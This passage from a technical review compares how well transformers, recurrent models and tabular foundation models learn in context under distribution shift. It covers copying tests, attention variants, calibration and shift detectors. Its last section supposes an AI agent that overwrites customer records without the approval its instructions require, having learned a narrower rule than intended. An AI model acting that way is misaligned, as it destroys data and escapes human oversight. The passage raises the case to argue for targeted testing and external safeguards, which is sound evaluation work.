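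| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy after a repeated run | 52 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy with gaps in the pattern | 9 | 45 | 71 | 94 |
| Copy the first of four tokens | 21 | 62 | 78 | 88 |
| Copy the second of four tokens | 3 | 13 | 22 | 40 |
| Copy the last of four tokens | 16 | 63 | 90 | 99 |
| Label by target token | 37 | 66 | 67 | 72 |

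The first row is strong evidence that a transformer trained on ordinary text can copy sequences unlike anything in its training. The fourth row shows that this ability can be narrow. Picking one of the four listed tokens at random would score 25 percent, so Pythia 12B didn't learn from the examples to copy the second token, although that rule is as simple as copying the first.

Niu and colleagues found that even plain copying was less accurate for rarer tokens. They used a token's number in the vocabulary as a rough measure of its rarity, since tokenizers usually assign low numbers to common strings. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between this number and copying accuracy was −0.76. During training, the ability to copy appeared first for common tokens, and the gap between common and rare tokens later narrowed but never closed.

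Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well for any tokens. The first claim is secure. The second rules out a perfect algorithm but not the induction circuit, which could work less well for rare tokens because the embeddings and output weights it relies on get less training for them.

These tests are well suited to comparing architectures, but Niu and colleagues ran them only on transformers. The phone-book test is still the closest equivalent for state-space models at a similar scale.

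### Changing only the attention function

An experiment from September 2026 changes a single component of a transformer, which avoids most of the difficulties of comparing whole architectures. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and replaced the softmax in some or all of the 12 heads per layer with a sigmoid. A sigmoid head gives token $j$ the weight

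$$a_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \log t\right),$$

where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, $d$ is the length of the key and $t$ is the number of tokens available. Unlike a softmax head, a sigmoid head weighs each token independently.

Kang and colleagues tested five mixtures with five random starting points each, using the same data in the same order. On held-out text from the training collection, perplexity was 21.26 with softmax alone and 21.79 with sigmoid alone, a difference of 2.5 percent. The differences were often much larger on other kinds of text:

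| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| News | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Tweets | 133.7 | 152.9 |
| Medical papers | 64.3 | 47.2 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 105.0 | 76.9 |

Softmax generally did better on short, informal text and sigmoid on long, technical text. We would expect design choices to matter more on unfamiliar text, based on the theory of training loss. The result also means that a comparison between transformers and recurrent networks depends on which transformer is used, since two transformers can differ this much on text unlike their training data. But perplexity on unfamiliar text measures prediction without worked examples, so a model with lower perplexity hasn't necessarily learned more from its prompt.

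### What could explain a difference, and what would settle it

Two pretrained models can perform differently for reasons other than architecture. The clearest is the amount of training data, as the MMLU results showed, and recent hybrids have trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Size also matters: Pythia's copying accuracy rises from 52 percent at 160 million parameters to 99 percent at 410 million, so a comparison near those sizes could favor whichever model happened to learn to copy first.

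Differences between tokenizers can also affect the results, and they are easier to overlook. One tokenizer may split a phone number into ten common tokens and another into four rarer ones, which changes how many tokens the model has to copy and how familiar they are. Later training can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. On the copying task with gaps, Llama 3.1 8B scores 94 percent before it is trained to follow instructions and 73 percent afterward.

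Even the best comparisons may not isolate the effect of architecture. Merrill and colleagues used a different selection of data and a larger batch size in Olmo Hybrid's second training stage than were used for Olmo 3 7B. Waleffe and colleagues trained all their models with the same settings, which is fair only if those settings suit each architecture. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which compares recurrent designs at 350 million parameters, concludes that such comparisons are meaningful only if they record scale, optimiser, learning rate and layer arrangement together.

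A clean test at scale would compare a full-attention transformer, a purely recurrent or state-space model, and a hybrid. All three would train on the same public data with the same tokenizer. The experimenters would tune the settings well for each model and train it from several random starting points. They would withhold some material from training, such as a writing system or a family of puzzles, because searching trillions of tokens afterwards can't rule out that the training data contains a close paraphrase of the test material. They would test the models at several points in training, before any instruction training.

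Comparing how well architectures handle new tasks would also require a familiar version of each task, so that we could measure how much a model's accuracy drops from the familiar version to the new one. A transformer that scores 90 on familiar prompts and 70 on new ones is better at the task than a recurrent model that scores 70 and 60, but its accuracy drops by 20 points, while the recurrent model's drops by only 10. Most published comparisons report only one accuracy per task, so we can't tell from them whether a model handles novelty well or is just better at everything.

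## Relying on in-context behaviour in new situations

A user or evaluator usually has one trained model and a set of test results, and must decide whether to rely on the model for untested prompts. Suppose the model follows the instructions in all of 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts. If its failure rate on such prompts were $p$, this result would have probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is below 5 percent when $p$ exceeds about 0.3 percent. The test is therefore good evidence of a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, but only for prompts from the same source.

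Now suppose that a share $q$ of the prompts in deployment are of a new kind, on which the model fails at an unknown rate $r$. The overall failure rate is then at most

$$(1-q)\times 0.003 + q\,r .$$

If 1 percent of prompts are new, this limit is from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, depending on $r$. More test prompts from the old source would shrink the first term but provide no information about $r$.

Any confidence about $r$ has to come from an assumption about which rule the model learned. Test prompts usually come from the support of the training data, and the lemma of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shows that training determines the best predictions only on that support. A model that learned the wrong rule can therefore get a perfect test score and fail only in deployment.

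### A convention given only in the prompt

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers and LSTMs on miniature languages. Each prompt contains 14 examples of made-up phrases and the colour sequences they stand for, and the model must translate a new phrase. The language changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can learn its conventions only from the examples. The transformer correctly translated 95.2 percent of new phrases from 200 validation languages, and the LSTM 87.8 percent.

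Suppose a prompt shows that "wif" means RED, "wif fep" means RED RED RED, and "dax fep" means BLUE YELLOW BLUE YELLOW BLUE YELLOW. The word "fep" evidently repeats whatever comes before it three times, so "dax" must mean BLUE YELLOW. But in training, every word like "dax" stood for one colour. A model could have learned to infer meanings from the examples either with or without the assumption that a single word means a single colour. Both rules give the same answers throughout training and in any ordinary test.

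Willkomm and colleagues' models behaved as if they had learned the second rule. Both architectures always worked out the missing meaning when it was one colour, but never when it was two colours, in which case they answered with one colour. This happened even when the models could reproduce all 14 examples perfectly, so a model's ability to repeat a convention is poor evidence that it will apply it correctly.

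Unfamiliar cases can look ordinary. In another test, Willkomm and colleagues demonstrated two functions, $f$ and $g$, and asked models to apply $f$, then $g$, then $f$ again. The sequence lengths and the form of each rule were familiar from training. In one version, the transformer answered both parts of the problem correctly 98.8 percent of the time when they were asked separately, but it never answered the whole problem correctly. It usually gave the answer for applying $f$ three times. The LSTM mostly failed on the parts as well.

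These were small models trained on nothing else. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large language models may have a similar problem, but they did not test any. The experiment therefore shows how test results can fail to predict behaviour in deployment, but not how often this happens.

### Tabular foundation models under shift

Tabular foundation models are a practical use of in-context learning. The user supplies a table of labelled rows, such as patients with known outcomes, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Two leading families, TabPFN and TabICL, learn to do this from millions of synthetic tables. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain in *When to Trust a PFN* that the labelled and unlabelled rows in each of these tables come from the same source. Training therefore never includes tables whose unlabelled rows differ systematically from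 the labelled ones.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three real data sets. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and report that shifts in the data lowered it by 0.003 to 0.060. The drop was smallest for predicting voter turnout in the southern United States from data on other regions, and largest for predicting lead exposure in children when household poverty differed. Unlike in the regression experiments, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better under shift. The researchers conclude that these models have no inherent robustness, although their breakdown by type of training data includes a few models that improved slightly. Because their measure depends only on ranking, it would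 not detect that a model's probabilities were all too high.

Other shifts reduce accuracy far more. Across the 14 shifts that Nguyen and colleagues studied with TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, their threshold for a harmful shift. They also tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version trained on synthetic tables whose source changes over time. All seven shifts remained harmful, and accuracy got worse on three of the data sets, so training on one kind of change evidently doesn't prepare a model for every other kind.

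### In-context reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model chooses actions and receives rewards. When it learns in context, its prompt contains its past observations, actions and rewards, and its behaviour improves over repeated attempts while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have compared several architectures in this setting, whereas tabular models are mostly transformers.

Algorithm distillation trains a model to imitate the records of an ordinary learning algorithm as it improves. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) reports that both a transformer and an LSTM learned in context with this method, though the transformer did consistently better. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks. Mamba did slightly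 better on two and clearly better on the other two. But *Decision Mamba* (2024) replaced attention with Mamba on a different collection of tasks and found attention more effective. These results don't support a general ranking. Beaussant and Mounsif's test tasks also differed from the training tasks only in details such as the target position or the required speed.

In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lu, Schroecker and colleagues tested models further from their training data. They trained a state-space model called S5 on six control tasks and randomly mixed the sensor readings and controls each time, which created many more distinct problems. On five held-out tasks, the model transferred well to some but failed to swing up a pendulum, a task whose observations, actions and rewards were all new. In a simpler experiment, S5 and a GRU trained on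 16 attempts per problem. When they were given 32, only S5 continued to perform well. Lu and colleagues left transformers out of both experiments because they ran too slowly on long sequences.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate on new families of task. Its agent stores recent experience in a small network that it keeps adjusting as it acts, and uses attention to look up summaries of earlier attempts. On robot-arm tasks from families absent from training, it succeeded a little over half the time. That was well ahead of several recurrent and transformer-based methods, but a user would still see many failures. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute its lead to architecture. Switching off the network's adjustments also made little difference on one of the two benchmarks with new families, so they probably don't explain the agent's success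 there.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on random decision problems with nine states. With its weights frozen, the model then improved its behaviour from batches of 20 steps in a new problem, a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the middle. This is good evidence that it had learned a general method for improving, although the new problem's inputs had to be the same size as those in training.

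### Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Failures would matter less if a model's confidence dropped whenever its accuracy did. A calibrated model is right, for example, on 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent. TabPFN does well on this in ordinary tests, and *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) ranks it first on average on two calibration measures. But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that this calibration holds only for tasks whose structure the synthetic training data capture.

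The loss function shows why. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers to give both a prediction $\hat y$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of its typical error, using the loss

$$\log\hat\sigma + \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

If the expected squared error after some prompt is $e^2$, the loss is lowest when the model's error estimate $\hat\sigma$ equals $e$, so training pushes the model to output its own typical error. This applies only to prompts that occur in training. For other prompts, training constrains the error estimate no more than it constrains the prediction.

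In the experiments, both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate stayed good under moderate changes of task, as long as the training tasks were varied enough. More variety also helped with shifted inputs, and removing positional encodings helped with longer prompts. The uncertainty estimate therefore depends on much the same training choices as the prediction, which is a reason to expect them to fail together.

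Confidence scores for language models have a similar weakness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence according to how often its repeated answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with this method and 0.14 with the model's raw token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the raw probabilities on different mathematics questions. The relationship between token probability and accuracy evidently changes from one data set to another.

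Confidence is more useful when measured over a whole batch of predictions. Nguyen and colleagues compared 15 existing warning signals on batches of 128 rows, with each signal set to give a false alarm on 5 percent of unshifted batches. Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to give different predictions on the new batch while still labelling some familiar rows correctly. If the model can easily learn to do both, the new batch probably differs from the familiar data. The table averages their results, in percent, over the seven harmful shifts and the seven others.

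| Signal | Alarms on harmful shifts | False alarms on other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 95 | 55 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 96 | 58 |
| Distance to nearest familiar rows | 86 | 86 |
| Gradient-based score (GradOrth) | 76 | 36 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77 | 53 |
| CALD with TabICL | 95 | 43 |

Plain confidence catches nearly all the harmful shifts, which is better than the theory alone would suggest. Its weakness is false alarms, which it raised every time on the data set where accuracy had *risen* by 9.4 points. CALD with TabICL reduces false alarms only moderately, and for these results Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate partly using data they knew to be shifted (they report similar average detection with a fixed rate). They also prove that no monitor of this general type can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts, because harm depends on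 where the model makes mistakes, and finding those requires labels. Their method does not cover shifts where the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed.

### What the practical checks can establish

Replacing familiar words with new symbols is a worthwhile test because it prevents a model from relying on stored associations. But passing it is weak evidence that the model can learn new kinds of rule. Willkomm and colleagues' models handled new symbols very well because every training prompt had required that skill.

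Flipping the labels is a more demanding test, and it suits cases where instructions must override a habit. An evaluator should repeat it after any further training, because in experiments by Singh and colleagues, transformers followed flipped labels early in training but ignored them later.

For numerical tasks, rescaling has the advantage that it doesn't require the right answer. If every label in the prompt is multiplied by $\alpha$, a sound regression method multiplies its prediction by $\alpha$ too. Naim and colleagues measured this with the ratio

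$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat f(x \mid \{x_i, \alpha y_i\})\big|}{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat f(x \mid \{x_i, y_i\})\big|},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction for $x$ given the examples. Least squares keeps it at about 1. For their transformers it fell well below 1 as $\alpha$ grew, so the check would have exposed the collapse outside the trained range. A good ratio isn't sufficient, because a model that always predicts the average label passes perfectly. Dividing each prompt's labels by their own scale, and multiplying the prediction back afterwards, should also produce a good ratio, yet Naim and colleagues found that it did not cure the failure under shift.

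Longer prompts are easy to construct and often reveal problems early. In the miniature languages, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98 to 65 percent as phrases grew from two to eight words, all within the trained range, and to 16 percent at nine words. Adding examples can also lower accuracy. A transformer trained with 15 examples per prompt scored 88 percent with 25 examples and 41 percent with 40, while an LSTM trained with 14 stayed between 80 and 83 percent as the number rose to 40.

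A classical estimator provides a second opinion on a transformer's predictions. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, a standard method that fits a function to the examples and puts an interval around each prediction. On one test function with 100 examples, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 1 percent of the target's spread, against 51 percent for TabPFN. On another with 400 examples, the Gaussian process had an error of 34 percent, against 11 percent for TabPFN. On a third, the Gaussian process was more accurate, but its intervals were much too narrow. Johnson and colleagues did not test distribution shifts. Their results suggest that a large disagreement between the two methods is worth investigating, but either method could be the one that is wrong.

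Retraining on examples of the new situation is the most direct remedy, since it brings that situation into the training distribution. Training on some combinations can also help with others. Willkomm and colleagues cite a visual-reasoning experiment in which removing two-step problems from training cut accuracy on three-step problems from 87 to 21 percent. But retraining requires someone to have noticed the new situation and collected correct answers for it. Otherwise, designers have to guess what the new situation will be like, as with Drift-Resilient TabPFN.

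### Rare novelty and instructions for oversight

Broad pretraining makes this less worrying for everyday use. Language models train on many glossaries, house styles, game rules and other local conventions, so an instruction that seems new to its author may be well within the range of their training data. More varied training also helped in many of the experiments that compared levels of variety, including those of Liu and colleagues. If someone reads each answer before using it, a rare failure does little harm.

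The argument is much weaker for instructions meant to keep a model under control. Suppose the prompt tells an AI agent to ask for approval before deleting customer records, and the agent always does so in tests with ordinary delete commands. It may have learned to ask before doing anything that destroys customer data, or only before using a delete command. If it learned the second rule, it would overwrite a table of customer records without asking.

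An average failure rate would hide this. Say the agent carries out a million tasks and the instruction applies to 100 of them, 20 in an unfamiliar form. If the agent fails to ask in half of those 20, it has failed on 0.001 percent of all its tasks but on 10 percent of the tasks the instruction applies to. Unfamiliar cases are probably more common among tasks where such an instruction matters than among tasks in general, because people write safeguards largely for unusual situations.

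An evaluator should therefore measure how often the model fails when the instruction applies, and write test cases where the intended rule gives a different answer from the rules the model is likely to follow instead. Nobody can list all of those rules, so the most serious risks also need a safeguard outside the prompt. For example, a database can block any deletion or overwriting of customer records without a person's approval, however the model has interpreted its instructions.
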